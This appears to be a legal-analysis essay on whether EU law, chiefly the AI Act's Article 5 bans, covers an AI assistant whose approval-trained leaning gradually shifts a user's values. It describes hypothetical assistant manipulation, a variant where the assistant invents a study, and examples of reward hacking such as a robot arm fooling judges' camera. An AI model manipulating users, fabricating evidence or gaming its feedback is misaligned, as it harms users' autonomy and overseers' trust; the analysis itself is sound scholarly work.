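# Legal prohibitions on manipulative AI and whether they reach conversation that changes a user's values

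## The example to be tested and the laws it meets

Several bodies of law forbid businesses or their AI systems from manipulating people. In the European Union, the AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, the Digital Services Act bans manipulative design on online platforms, and consumer law bans deception and undue pressure in selling. The people who drafted these rules were thinking of wrongs such as images flashed too fast to notice, screens that hide how to cancel a subscription, and purchases the buyer did not want. An AI assistant that talks with the same person for months can affect her in a different way, by changing what she counts as living well and not only what she believes or buys. "Value-shifting conversation" here means repeated conversation that has this effect.

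Others have already raised this possibility. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a study written mostly by researchers at Google, expected people to consult assistants when making long-term plans or choosing life goals. They listed as one possible harm that small shifts in behaviour could add up to a loss of control over the course of one's life. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, raised a related worry about European law, that a chatbot could worsen someone's state of mind over weeks, months or years of conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook wrote mainly about therapeutic chatbots and users with mental illness, where few people would dispute that something had gone wrong. The case is harder for the law when the user was well before the conversations began and is content with the result.

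### The test case

A 34-year-old woman living in an EU country pays a monthly subscription for a general-purpose AI assistant, sold to her by the company that developed it. The assistant keeps notes on past conversations and uses them in later ones. Six years ago she left university with a thesis and two courses unfinished, and most of her close friends from that time now live in other cities. Two or three evenings a week for eight months, she asks the assistant whether to finish her degree, how to find the time, and whether to travel to see friends who no longer write much.

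The company trained the assistant partly on users' ratings of its replies. Nobody there has a view on whether people should finish degrees, but the replies lean against it. In the first month, the user asks for a study plan, and the assistant gives her a workable one but ends by saying that a life can be complete without a certificate. When she brings up her friends, it talks mostly about the peace of letting friendships change. By the fourth month, she describes her thesis as pressure. The assistant records in its notes that the degree causes her stress, and its later replies build on that note, treating ambition as a source of tension and acceptance as a kind of maturity. She never asks for the case for finishing, and the assistant doesn't offer it.

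In the eighth month she withdraws from the university. She used to judge a week by what she got done and whom she saw, and now she judges it by how calm she felt. Her friends are as distant as before, but she minds less. When her sister asks, she says she is happier than she was a year ago, and she means it. Nothing the assistant told her was false. Each of its replies, read alone, would seem kind and sensible, and a friend might have given the same advice. The example leaves open whether the advice was good.

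Four variants each alter one part of this base version and keep the rest.

- OPEN: the assistant tells her early on, and repeats from time to time, that its replies tend to favour acceptance over striving. Each time it also sets out the case for finishing the degree and for seeking out her friends.
- FALSE CLAIM: the assistant cites research showing that adults who go back to finish a degree end up less satisfied than those who let it go. No such research exists.
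- COMMERCIAL: the company has noticed that users who receive soothing replies renew more often and stay longer in the app, and it has tuned the assistant to raise renewals and time spent.
- VULNERABLE: the user is 15, with a school qualification in place of the degree, or she is the same adult but has depression.

### How training on approval can produce a leaning

The base version of the example doesn't require anyone to have a hidden purpose. Developers commonly build an assistant in two stages. They first train a model on a very large body of writing to predict text. They then collect people's judgements of its replies, often by asking them to choose between two answers to the same message. They use these judgements to train a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer, and adjust the assistant so that its replies score well on that prediction.

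Suppose that 55 of every 100 people who compare a soothing reply with an equally accurate one urging effort prefer the soothing one. Their preference is honest, but training can magnify it. In the usual mathematical set-up, the model that scores replies turns this split into a score difference of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. The developer rewards the assistant for high scores and penalises it for drifting from its earlier behaviour. The best trade-off multiplies the odds of a soothing reply by e^(0.2/β), where β is the weight on the penalty. With β at 0.1 that factor is about 7.4, so an assistant that soothed half the time before training would soothe about 88 per cent of the time after it. These figures are illustrative. A developer who notices the shift can raise the penalty or correct the ratings, but may not notice it, because a shift towards soothing replies does not look like an error.

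Timing adds to the effect because a user rates a reply within moments, by how it reads at the time, and no rating records what she thinks three years later about the thesis she abandoned. Memory can also reinforce the effect. After the assistant soothes a user about ambition, she can talk more about stress, which the assistant records in its notes and then treats as more reason to soothe her.

Gabriel and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a poorly aligned system trained on human feedback could have an incentive to manipulate its user, because manipulation would earn it more reward. They report no measurement of this. They also observe that when a developer optimises a system continuously, it becomes hard to tell whether the system is learning what users prefer or steering them towards behaviour that suits its own objective. High ratings for soothing replies don't settle the question,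 since people may give them because the replies did them good. A different pool of raters might have rewarded replies that urge people to act, and produced an assistant that talks contented people into restlessness.

The COMMERCIAL variant differs in that the company picks the target. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of a fitness assistant that claims to serve the user's health but also serves engagement, meaning the time and attention users give it. The replies she reads could be identical in both variants.

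### What changed, and by what kind of influence

Conversation can change a belief, a choice or a value, and the eight months changed more than one of these. A belief is about how things are. She might come to think, for example, that employers in her field care little about the degree, and new facts can correct that. A choice is something she does, such as withdrawing from the university, and it leaves a dated record. A value is the standard by which she judges how her life is going. When that standard shifts from accomplishment and company to calm, facts about employers won't reverse the shift, because it doesn't rest on a mistake about employers. The new standard also leads her to look back on the choice as a relief, when she would have considered it a loss by the old one.

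Influence also differs in how it works. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, places manipulation alongside rational persuasion, deception and coercion. Four lines to the same user, one for each concept, can illustrate them.

Persuasion offers reasons and leaves her to weigh them: "Finishing would take most of your weekends until June, but you have told me you want it for its own sake, so which matters more to you?" Deception, as Gabriel and colleagues define it, aims to make someone believe something false: "Your university does not readmit anyone after five years", when it does. Coercion leaves her no acceptable alternative: "Re-enrol, and your employer will receive everything you told me about last winter." Manipulation bypasses her judgment: "People who are at ease with themselves don't need a certificate to prove it." That last sentence contains no threat and perhaps no falsehood, but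 it makes the wish to finish feel like an admission of weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists a similar tactic among ten everyday examples: making someone feel bad about herself and presenting the option the manipulator opposes as one that will confirm the feeling.

Most of what the assistant wrote in the base version is milder than that, and philosophers would disagree about how to class it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most theories of manipulation into three rough families: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a well-known theory of the first kind, which defines manipulation as hidden influence that the target is unaware of and could not easily notice. Whether the assistant's replies count as manipulation on that theory depends largely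 on whether an attentive user would have noticed their leaning after a few months. A known difficulty for the theory is that most people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, though both are hard to miss. The entry also raises the possibility that even purely informational influence might manipulate through the selection of what to present, which is closer to the test case. Krook finds that usage varies between medicine, politics and law, with deception or trickery as the common element. A reader who accepts that element has to decide whether eight months of true but one-sided replies amount to a trick.

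The depth of the change also makes value-shifting conversation hard to classify. Philosophers who write about free will use "manipulation" for the wholesale reprogramming of a person's mind, usually by extraordinary means such as brain engineering or indoctrination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this global manipulation, distinguishes it from ordinary manipulation, and notes that few authors have explored the connection between the two. Value-shifting conversation falls somewhere between them because it works by ordinary means, such as advice, but changes the values that guide the user's other choices.

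The VULNERABLE variant adds the concept of exploitation, which Gabriel and colleagues define as taking unfair advantage of a person's circumstances. They cite an online casino that uses predictors of gambling addiction to choose which players to offer free bets just as they are about to leave. A person can be exploited without ending up worse off overall. For example, a traveller dying of thirst gains by buying water at an extortionate price, but the seller has still exploited the traveller.

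### Kinds of EU legal text

European rules on manipulation appear in both regulations and directives, the two main forms of binding EU legislation. The European Commission's *Types of EU law* explains that a regulation applies directly and uniformly in every member state as soon as it enters into force. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own national law, generally within two years. A regulation therefore binds a company directly, but for most purposes a directive binds it only through the national law that implements it.

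Both laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the legislation. Recitals impose no duties, but courts use them to find the purpose of an article when its wording is unclear.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, also issues guidelines on how it interprets a law, and the most important for the test case are its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Germany's Bundesnetzagentur stresses in *Prohibited practices* that these are not binding and that the Court of Justice of the European Union gives the authoritative interpretation. They carry weight in practice because the AI Act leaves so much undefined. The Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that the Act defines neither "subliminal techniques" nor "purposefully manipulative techniques", and that the guidelines fill the gap. The guidelines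 also include a remark that some banned techniques may affect how people form values and opinions, as well as how they make decisions.

A proposal is a draft law that the Commission has sent to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. They can amend it and decide whether to adopt it, and it is not legally binding until they do.

### The laws

The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, governs AI systems that companies place on the EU market, put into service or use there. Two of its bans concern manipulation: Article 5(1)(a) covers harmful manipulative and deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of certain vulnerabilities. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, both bind providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use one under their own authority. The company in the test case is a provider.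 The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm White & Case lists its main changes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They include later deadlines for high-risk systems and new bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, but no change to the two manipulation bans. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

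The Digital Services Act regulates online intermediaries, from hosting companies to social networks, and has applied in full since 17 February 2024. Its Article 25 addresses dark patterns, which are designs of a screen, menu or process that deceive or manipulate users or impair their free choice. The article binds only online platforms, which are services that store information from users and spread it to the public at the users' request.

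The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the EU's general law on how traders treat consumers, online and off. Member states have had to apply their national versions since December 2007. It applies to all traders, including a company that sells subscriptions to an assistant, and covers their commercial practices, meaning conduct directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product.

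On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace that directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. The proposal would re-enact the substance of the directive and add nearly twenty new obligations (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). One is a ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces. It would bind every trader with an online interface, whereas Article 25 of the Digital Services Act applies only to platforms. The rules would apply twelve months after entry into force. Parliament and Council have not yet taken positions.

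The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, matters only where the user is 15. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, it aims to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems. It would limit the ability of children under 15 to open accounts by themselves on certain social networks and video-sharing platforms. Euractiv reported in *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said chatbots and assistants could no longer act as "human friends" to minors.

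Countries outside the EU rely mostly on general consumer laws, which apply to businesses and long predate AI assistants. Some US states have added laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner.

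## Manipulative techniques and exploited vulnerabilities in the EU AI Act

Each of the AI Act's two bans on manipulation applies only when a forbidden means leads to a forbidden result. The means is a technique in Article 5(1)(a) and the exploitation of a vulnerability in Article 5(1)(b). Both bans define the result in nearly the same way, as a material distortion of a person's behaviour that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

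### The conditions of the two bans

In its guidelines, the European Commission divides Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold at once:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
3. The technique has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group. It does so by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", which leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
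4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) also has four:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability that a person or a specific group has "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation".
3. The exploitation has the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of that person, or of someone in that group.
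4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or another person, or is reasonably likely to.

For both bans, the Commission also expects a plausible causal link from the technique or exploitation to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum counts this link as a fifth condition. Article 5(1)(b) does not require anyone to have impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains in paragraph 113 that the vulnerability has already reduced that ability.

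The company in the test case meets the first condition as the assistant's provider. The bans also apply to general-purpose systems. In paragraph 40, the European Commission uses a general-purpose chatbot as an example and expects the provider to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation before putting it on the market. However, the Commission says in paragraph 57 that the scope of all the Article 5 bans should be interpreted narrowly, partly because breaches carry the Act's highest fines. A narrow interpretation helps the company wherever the wording is open, as it often is on the question of means.

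### How the wording changed between 2021 and 2024

The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, covered much less. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, reported the two examples that the Commission used in briefings: an inaudible sound played in lorry cabs to keep drivers on the road for longer than is safe, and a talking doll that draws a child into dangerous challenges by presenting them as a game. They found the examples far-fetched and predicted that the bans would have little practical effect.

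One of their objections was to the draft's intent requirement. The draft banned systems that used a technique "in order to" distort behaviour, and few vendors would admit to wanting that. A vendor could also sell a general-purpose system and leave its customers to configure it for manipulation. The draft ban would not have covered the base version of the test case, in which nobody at the company had any view on what the user should do with her life.

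| | Commission draft, April 2021 | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques in (a) | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative, deceptive | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative, deceptive |
| Link between means and distortion | "In order to" distort | Objective or effect | Objective or effect |
| Whom (b) protects | Members of a specific group | A person or a specific group | A person or a specific group |
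| Vulnerabilities in (b) | Age, physical or mental disability | Age, physical or mental ability, social or economic situation, known or predicted personality traits | Age, disability, a specific social or economic situation |

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) commented on Parliament's text while it was still under negotiation. It argued for replacing "personality traits", which the text left undefined, with a broader category of psychological traits, such as suggestibility and how easily the arrangement of options sways a person.

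They also wanted the ban to cover the distortion of preferences as well as behaviour. They argued that a system that learns what a user likes adapts its conduct to what it has learned, which influences what she does and, in turn, what she comes to like. The system therefore changes her preferences while learning them. They warned that a distortion of preferences might lead to harmful behaviour only much later, and that a law that covers only behaviour could miss it in the meantime. The test case is similar, since the user spends months coming to see her thesis as pressure before she does anything about it.

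Lawmakers adopted neither proposal. The final text does not include personality traits and refers only to behaviour and decisions, so a change in someone's values can matter under Article 5 only through the decisions it affects.

### Where the definitions come from

The Act does not define subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, but Recital 29 gives a few indications. It describes subliminal components as "audio, image, video stimuli that persons cannot perceive", and adds other manipulative or deceptive techniques that subvert or impair a person's autonomy, decision-making or free choice.

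Almost everything else comes from the Commission's guidelines, which it published as an approved draft on 4 February 2025. The European Commission (2025) said then that they would apply once it had formally adopted them in every official language. It did so in July 2025, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), an entry on an Italian legal website. The definitions are in paragraphs 63 to 75 of the February text.

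### Subliminal techniques

Most of the European Commission's examples are stimuli that nobody consciously notices, such as images flashed during a video, spoken messages masked by other sounds, and pictures hidden inside other pictures. One example is a game headset that reads brain activity and secretly trains the player's brain to give away bank details. An assistant that replies in text does nothing like this, because the user can read every word.

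The definition in paragraph 65 is much wider than these examples. Under it, a subliminal technique can influence behaviour while the person remains unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of "its effects on the person's decision-making or value- and opinion-formation". The wording is almost identical to a definition that Franklin and colleagues recommended for the Act in 2023. They took it from other researchers, who had contrasted it with the narrow, traditional idea of an unnoticed stimulus. Franklin and colleagues preferred the wide definition because a person can be fully aware of a stimulus and still not realise that it is manipulating her. Two of the Commission's own examples seem to fit only the wide definition: altering a user's sense of time, and misdirection (drawing attention to some content so that the person does not notice other content).

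The base version fits this wide definition fairly well. The user knows what the assistant wrote about degrees, but not that its replies leaned one way for eight months or that this affected how she now judges a week. When she mentions her friends, the assistant talks about the peace of letting friendships change, which could count as misdirection.

There are good reasons to doubt that a court would accept the guidelines' wide definition. The guidelines cannot widen the Act, which refers to techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", and the recital's examples are things that people cannot perceive. The definition is also too broad if read literally. It would cover the influence of a novel or an older sibling, because few people could say how either shaped their values, but that influence is not subliminal in any ordinary sense. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the reference to the formation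 of values and opinions highly subjective and expects it to be hard to apply. Readable text that leans in one direction is probably not a subliminal technique, although the Commission has left room to argue that it is.

The reference to values also does not clearly extend to the other two kinds of technique, purposefully manipulative and deceptive ones, which the European Commission defines by their influence on behaviour. In paragraph 78, which applies to all three kinds, the Commission counts interference with how people form opinions and beliefs as part of the impairment that the ban requires. In paragraph 88 it gives the example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to influence users' "feelings, dispositions, and opinions". But in discussing Article 5(1)(a) it mentions values only under subliminal techniques. The difference may matter little in practice, because paragraph 74 allows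 a technique to be both manipulative and subliminal. An authority that relied on this overlap would still have to show that the user was unaware of the influence.

### Deceptive techniques and invented facts

The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices define a deceptive technique, in paragraph 70, as one that presents false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. No human has to intend the deception. The Commission notes that a system may learn to deceive because doing so improves its performance at the task it was built for. Its examples include a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to scam someone, and a system that recognises when it is being tested and stops its bad behaviour until the test is over.

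Franklin and colleagues describe an experiment in which training on human approval produced deception. Researchers trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a ball and rewarded it according to what human judges saw through a camera. The arm learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grasp. The definition of deception proposed by Franklin and colleagues focuses on cases like this, in which a system creates a false impression of its own goals, abilities, workings or effects, but it also covers systems that misrepresent what they know.

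In the FALSE CLAIM variant, the assistant cites research that does not exist, on a point that matters a great deal to the user's decision. This would meet either definition, except that the citation could be a hallucination, meaning fabricated information that the developers did not intend the model to produce. In paragraph 73, the European Commission accepts that a system that presents false information "incidentally" may fall outside the definition, given the limits of current technology. This applies particularly if the provider has told users about those limits and built in safeguards, and if the system is neither intended for nor used in sensitive contexts where serious consequences are likely, such as health, education or elections. The Future of Privacy Forum summarises this as a rule that hallucinations are not a prohibited practice if the provider has disclosed that they may occur.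 The Commission's wording is more tentative, and it considers safeguards and the context of use as well as disclosure.

The company would therefore need safeguards as well as a notice under the chat window that the assistant can make mistakes. It would also have to consider whether the word "education" covers what its assistant does. The word most naturally suggests schools and examinations, but advising someone for eight months on whether to finish a degree is closely related.

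A single made-up study looks like an accident, but if the assistant regularly makes up studies and they always favour giving up, the more natural explanation is that training rewarded the habit. In that case, the Commission's remark about learned deception fits better than its allowance for hallucinations.

Nothing in the base version is false, but the definition also covers misleading information. The European Commission notes in paragraph 80 that, according to the Court of Justice, even accurate information can mislead consumers through the way a trader presents it. Someone could therefore argue that eight months of true replies misled the user by leaving out the case for finishing. The argument is not strong, because the Commission is discussing how to assess a distorted decision, not what makes a technique deceptive.

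### Whether a trained habit can be "purposefully" manipulative

The base version is more likely to fall under the remaining kind of technique, the purposefully manipulative. In paragraph 67, the European Commission describes these techniques as "designed or objectively aim to" influence, alter or control behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy and free choice. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's circumstances. Examples include background sound that raises users' anxiety and a system that writes highly persuasive messages tailored to an individual's personal data. The assistant's habit of building on its own note about the user's stress resembles the tailored messages, but it is harder to classify as purposeful because nobody chose it.

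Some lawyers would answer that a technique is purposeful only if a person had the purpose. This is the ordinary meaning of the word, and the structure of Article 5(1)(a) supports it. The lawmakers replaced "in order to" with "objective or effect" for the distortion of behaviour, but they described the techniques they added to the ban as "purposefully" manipulative. If an unplanned effect were enough for the technique as well, "purposefully" would be redundant. The Commission's preference for narrow interpretation also supports this reading, which would put the base version outside the ban, whatever it did to the user.

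The European Commission takes the opposite view and looks for the purpose in how the system behaves. Paragraph 69 extends the ban to systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". The Commission says this can happen because the training data contains many instances of manipulation, or because a system learns to use manipulation to "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training on approval used in the test case. The text of the Act offers some support, because the subject of "deploys" in Article 5(1)(a) is the AI system, not a company or person. The Act's definition of an AI system also allows for implicit objectives that nobody programmed. In paragraph 84, the Commission applies this approach to a well-being chatbot that pushes some users into dangerous exercise. The ban can apply if the provider took no suitable preventive measures,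 even if it never meant the chatbot to do this.

This view needs some account of what it is for software to aim at something. Franklin and colleagues adopt a test that relies only on what a system does. A system aims at an outcome through an action when:

- it could have acted otherwise;
- it can recognise when the outcome has happened;
- it predicts that the action will bring the outcome about;
- the outcome is to its advantage.

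They would then call a technique purposefully manipulative if training rewarded it, the system used it to pursue an outcome, and the person was largely unaware of how the system was trying to change her.

In the base version, the assistant plausibly passes if the outcome is a good rating. It could have replied differently, training rewarded good ratings, and it has in effect learned which replies earn them. It probably fails if the outcome is a lasting change in what the user counts as living well, because people rated each reply right away and training never rewarded a change that took months. The shift in her values looks like a by-product of training for good ratings.

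The COMMERCIAL variant removes much of this difficulty. The company tuned the assistant to raise renewals, which come months into a subscription, so a lasting change that kept the user subscribing would have counted as success. The company chose that target, so there is also a human purpose. It could reply that every business tries to keep its customers, and Recital 29 protects common and legitimate commercial practices from being treated as manipulative in themselves. But the European Commission writes in paragraph 129 that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the expense of the person's autonomy and well-being, which describes COMMERCIAL much better than the base version.

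#### The exception for incidental manipulation

The European Commission takes a broad view of purposefully manipulative techniques, but it excludes manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided that the company took appropriate measures where significant harm was reasonably likely. The guidelines do not define "incidental".

"Incidental" is better read as something like a chance occurrence than as a side effect of training a system for something else. The second reading would exempt the base version, but it would also exempt manipulation that games human feedback, which is always a side effect of training for approval and which the Commission gives as an example of what the ban covers. Franklin and colleagues likewise distinguish manipulation by random chance from a systematic pattern. The assistant in the earlier illustration, which soothes in 88 per cent of its replies, shows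 a systematic pattern. The company would also struggle to point to any preventive measures, because it never checked whether the replies leaned one way.

#### What the 2026 amendments add

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of July that year, left both manipulation bans unchanged but provides a new argument about "purposefully". Alongside new bans on certain sexual material, it adds paragraph 1a to Article 5. Under that paragraph, a provider is responsible if generating the material is the system's intended purpose. The provider is also responsible if the system's design, training or capabilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

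Paragraph 1a contains a rule for unintended results of training, but it applies only to the new bans, and lawmakers did not write one for manipulation. This omission is weaker evidence than it looks that "purposefully" requires a human purpose, because paragraph 1a limits the new bans, which would otherwise catch any system that ever produced the material. A recital in the official version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), presents the paragraph as a way of defining clearly how far the obligations of providers and deployers extend. Lawmakers had no need to add the same limit to the manipulation bans, which already had limits of their own.

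Only the Court of Justice can settle the dispute. For now, the Commission's view is more likely to prevail in practice, because the Commission expects national authorities to draw on its guidelines. A company defending the base version would rely on the view that requires a human purpose, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

### Lawful persuasion

Paragraphs 127 to 133 of the European Commission's guidelines describe influence that the ban does not cover. Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but the Commission expects it to be open about the system's objectives and how it works, to provide relevant and accurate information, and to help people evaluate that information and choose freely. The Commission also says that a language-learning app that uses subliminal techniques is not manipulative if it operates openly and the learner freely consents.

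The OPEN variant matches this description closely, because the assistant discloses its leaning and sets out the other side each time. However, disclosure is not a complete defence, because the Commission reads Recital 29 as extending the ban to techniques that people cannot control or resist even when they know about them. Still, it would be hard to show that a healthy adult could not resist advice that came with the opposing arguments.

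A notice that the user is talking to an AI helps the company less. The European Commission treats such notices as a way to reduce the risk of deception, but adds in a footnote that the ban may still apply in some cases. In the base version, such a notice would not disclose the leaning in the replies.

The base version is therefore not lawful persuasion as the Commission describes it. The information was accurate, but the assistant did not set out the alternatives, and nobody explained the leaning because nobody had noticed it. That probably does not help the company on this point, since the Commission's test in paragraph 130 is what the affected person is aware of. But influence that is not lawful persuasion is not automatically a forbidden technique. The guidelines cover open persuasion and covert manipulation at length but contain little about accurate, well-meant, one-sided advice, which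 is what the user received.

### Exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation

Article 5(1)(b) requires no special technique, so even ordinary, truthful conversation can fall under it if it exploits a vulnerability the Act covers. The European Commission reads "vulnerability" broadly, as any cognitive, emotional, physical or other susceptibility that affects a person's decisions, but the susceptibility must result from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and this list is closed. An adult who is merely suggestible or eager to please, even unusually so, has no protection under this ban because personality traits were dropped from the text.

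The 15-year-old in the VULNERABLE variant has a listed vulnerability, her age. The Commission counts everyone under 18 as a child and describes children as especially prone to forming attachments to AI systems. It writes in paragraph 116 that children may be unable to resist practices that keep them dependent on a service, and that this could contribute to shaping their values and beliefs in potentially harmful ways. For adults, it mentions values only when discussing subliminal techniques. The passage on children fits a 15-year-old using the COMMERCIAL assistant better than one using the base assistant, which was not built to keep users dependent.

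It is less certain that depression counts as a disability. The European Commission uses the definition in EU accessibility law, which requires a long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairment that, together with other barriers, hinders a person's full participation in society. Depression that has lasted for years and keeps someone from working or studying could plausibly meet this definition. A single episode of a few months may not last long enough. The guidelines mention depression several times as a harm that AI systems can cause, but do not specify when it counts as a disability. Their nearest example is a therapeutic chatbot for people with mental disabilities that exploits their limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products, but a user with depression may have no such limitation.

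The Commission explains in paragraph 109 of its guidelines that a "specific" social or economic situation means a legal status or membership of a vulnerable group, such as people in extreme poverty or ethnic minorities. Temporary conditions such as unemployment or heavy debt can also count. Loneliness and grievances do not, because anyone may experience them, although exploiting them may come under Article 5(1)(a). The guidelines do not mention grief, but the same reasoning would exclude it, since almost everyone loses somebody. Grief that developed into a long-term mental impairment might be covered as a disability. The user in the base version therefore has none of the listed vulnerabilities.

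The prohibition applies only if the system exploits a listed vulnerability, not merely if the user has one. The European Commission defines exploitation as "objectively making use" of a vulnerability in a harmful way, which suggests that it need not be intentional. One of its examples is a chatbot that answers migrants' questions, detects their discontent and pushes them towards extremist views. An assistant that records a depressed user's stress and bases its replies on that record works in a similar way, although it pushes her towards giving up a degree rather than towards violence.

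Paragraph 110 makes the standard look stricter. In it, the Commission says that a system that disadvantages poor people only because its training data is biased does not automatically exploit them, since it does not specifically target them. But a provider does count as exploiting them if it knows about the unlawful discrimination and the significant harm likely to follow, and does not correct it. If authorities applied this reasoning to depression, the outcome would depend largely on whether the company knew how its assistant affected depressed users.

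The Commission also has a rule for cases in which both bans might apply. If the influence works regardless of the person's vulnerability, Article 5(1)(a) takes precedence, and the authority considers the vulnerability when it assesses the effects. If the system targets or exploits a listed group, Article 5(1)(b) applies. The assistant in the test case learned to soothe everyone, so the case of a user who is 15 or has depression would probably fall under Article 5(1)(a) and its dispute over "purposefully", unless the evidence showed that the assistant treated such users differently.

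## Whether a changed value is a distorted decision

Even if an authority accepted that the assistant in the test case used a forbidden technique, it would have to show that the technique materially distorted the user's behaviour and, under Article 5(1)(a), identify a decision. Her idea of a good week changed most over the eight months, and it is not obvious that "behaviour" or "decision" covers such a change.

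### The words of the requirement

The AI Act defines neither "behaviour" nor "decision". In ordinary use, behaviour is anything a person does, including habits she never thinks about. A decision is narrower, because it requires her to choose one course knowing she could take another. Article 5(1)(b) requires only distorted behaviour, while under Article 5(1)(a) the distortion must cause someone to "take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". The European Commission loosens this in paragraph 77 of its guidelines by referring to causing people "to behave in a way or to take a decision". The quoted clause in Article 5(1)(a) mentions only a decision, and a court that interpreted the ban narrowly would probably disregard the Commission's added words.

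The decision need not involve money. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that the 2021 draft, unlike consumer law, covered non-economic decisions, although they thought its harm requirement made this less important. The final text is not limited to economic decisions either, so a decision to leave a university can qualify.

For a decision to be "informed", the European Commission expects the person to understand the relevant information, which paragraph 79 lists as the available options, the risks and benefits of each, and the AI system's possible effects on her behaviour. Franklin and colleagues had proposed a stricter definition in 2023, which required full comprehension of the information, outcomes and alternatives. Few people have that level of understanding when they choose a course of study. Their definition also required the absence of manipulative techniques, so proving the technique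 would automatically prove that the decision was uninformed. The Commission's definition is more workable. Both definitions include knowledge of the system's influence, which the user in the base version lacks.

The European Commission describes "appreciably impairing" in paragraph 78 as a substantial reduction in someone's ability to make informed and autonomous decisions. A person who has not heard one side of a question, but could hear it by asking, has lost little of that ability. The user could have asked the assistant, her sister or the university for the case for finishing at any time. But by the fourth month she thought of her thesis as pressure, and people rarely look for arguments in favour of something they see that way.

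According to paragraph 81, the authority should normally consider the ability of an average member of the group that the system affects, but it may consider a specific individual's ability where the influence is highly personalised. The assistant's notes make it reasonable to consider the user herself here. The authority could then take into account her six years of unfinished work and her distant friends, which might make her easier to sway than most adults.

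The words "would not have otherwise taken" call for a comparison, and the Act does not specify what to compare with. There are at least three possibilities:

- she never had an assistant;
- she had the same assistant without the leaning;
- she had the same conversations but knew about the leaning.

Comparing her with someone who had no assistant is too broad, because it would also count the effects of good advice. The word "thereby" in Article 5(1)(a) ties the decision to the impairment, which favours a comparison with someone who had the same assistant without the leaning. The European Commission's guidelines give some support for a comparison with someone who knew about the leaning, since paragraph 128 describes manipulation as leading people to decisions they might not have made "if they were fully aware of the influences at play". The last two comparisons can give different answers. A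 user in the OPEN variant might withdraw from the university despite knowing about the leaning, even though she would have stayed without it.

On the facts of the base version, none of these comparisons establishes whether her decision to withdraw was distorted. She had left the degree unfinished for six years before the conversations began, and she might have withdrawn anyway.

### An argument that value change escapes the ban

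A lawyer for the company could argue as follows:

1. Article 5(1)(a) protects people's decisions from distortion.
2. A value is not a decision.
3. The decisions the user took after her values changed were informed and fitted her new values.
4. A decision that is informed and fits the values of the person taking it is not distorted.
5. Therefore neither the change in her values nor her withdrawal from the university falls under the ban.

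Premise 1, that the ban protects decisions, closely follows the text. In paragraph 59, the European Commission describes the aim of both bans more broadly, as protecting individual autonomy and well-being. A court can use a law's aim to interpret an unclear word, but could hardly use that aim to replace "decision" with "outlook". But the premise fails for Article 5(1)(b), which requires no decision. If the user is 15 and the assistant exploited her age, an authority could rely on her conduct alone, such as spending less time on schoolwork or with friends.

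**Premise 2, that a value is not a decision,** holds in the base version, because the user did not choose calm over accomplishment on any particular evening. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, also separates the two. It distinguishes between inaccurate beliefs, value judgements that are not authentically a person's own, and actions that do not match the person's values. In one of its examples, someone is considering whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She has the facts right, but an assistant presses her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs should override protecting the forest. Her value judgement has changed before she has done anything about the development.

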